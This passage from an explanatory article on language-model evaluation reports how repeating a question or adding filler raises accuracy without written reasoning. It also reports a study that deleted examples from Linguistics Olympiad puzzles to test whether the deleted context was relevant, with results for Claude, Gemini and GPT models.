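Repeating the question worked about as well. In a related test that required adding two recalled numbers, including the question five times raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 65% to 85% when the prompt contained no worked examples. The Gemini results are slightly less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. The study counted an answer as wrong if the service returned any reasoning with it, but this check could have missed some hidden reasoning.

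A likely explanation is that each extra token gives the model another position at which to process the question before it answers. The filler allows more lookups to run in parallel, but it can't lengthen the sequence of lookups because it doesn't add layers. Repeating the question also lets every word of the second copy attend to the whole question, which the early words of the first copy can't do.

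This is compatible with the harm from distractors because the filler contains no competing chain of reasoning and is short compared with the tens of thousands of tokens in the tests of attention dilution. Unrelated text can also lower accuracy by making a model stop reasoning too soon, but here the model isn't allowed to write any reasoning. Filler is still a poor substitute for written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 97% of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing.

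### A higher score after deleting needed facts

Since irrelevant text can help, a drop in accuracy after deletion doesn't prove that the deleted text was relevant. Deleting relevant text also doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted examples from 53 puzzles written for the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to translate new ones. The examples are supposed to contain everything the solver needs.

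To find the examples that matter most, they defined the Question Damage Score:

$$D_Q(j) = \text{number of questions that need a word found only in example } j$$

A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Two questions need that word, so the third example scores 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scores above zero.

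The researchers deleted the highest-scoring example from each puzzle and, in a separate version, a random example. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 to write "N/A" if the remaining information was insufficient, but the models rarely did. Deleting the highest-scoring example lowered all three models' average scores, though only Gemini's drop, from 0.730 to 0.662, was statistically significant.

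Shortening a puzzle did not always lower Gemini's score. Given the official answers, Gemini also judged whether each shortened puzzle still supported them. In 21 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original, and in seven of these it scored higher. On the Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 when an example that two tests had marked as necessary was removed.

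This can happen even when the example is relevant. The model may know the language from its training. The puzzles include Welsh, Swedish and Turkish, and Gemini still scored 0.27 on average with all the examples removed. The model may also reconstruct a missing word from parts that recur in other words, a possibility the damage score doesn't account for. Gemini judged only 33 of the 46 vulnerable puzzles unsolvable after the targeted deletion.

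Deleting an example can also raise the score for a whole puzzle, because the example may be necessary for one question but a distractor for the others. Majmudar and Filatova argue that removing information shouldn't improve performance if the model relies on the examples, but the total could rise for this reason even if the model uses the examples throughout.

Chance probably explains some of the cases as well. Each model tried each version only once, and Gemini's score also fell on 14 puzzles after deletions it had labeled harmless. On one of these, an Ulwa puzzle, it fell from 1.00 to 0.60. On the Yawalapiti puzzle, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.59 after a supposedly damaging deletion and fell to 0.32 after a supposedly harmless one.

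In the family puzzle, a model might wrongly answer "Finn" when given all four facts, but without "Ana is the mother of Ben" it may guess "Cara" and be right. The deleted sentence was still necessary. Changing a fact is a better test of its relevance than deleting it. If Ana were Eli's mother and Dora were Ben's, the correct answer would be Finn, so the sentence about Ana is relevant regardless of how any model scores without it.
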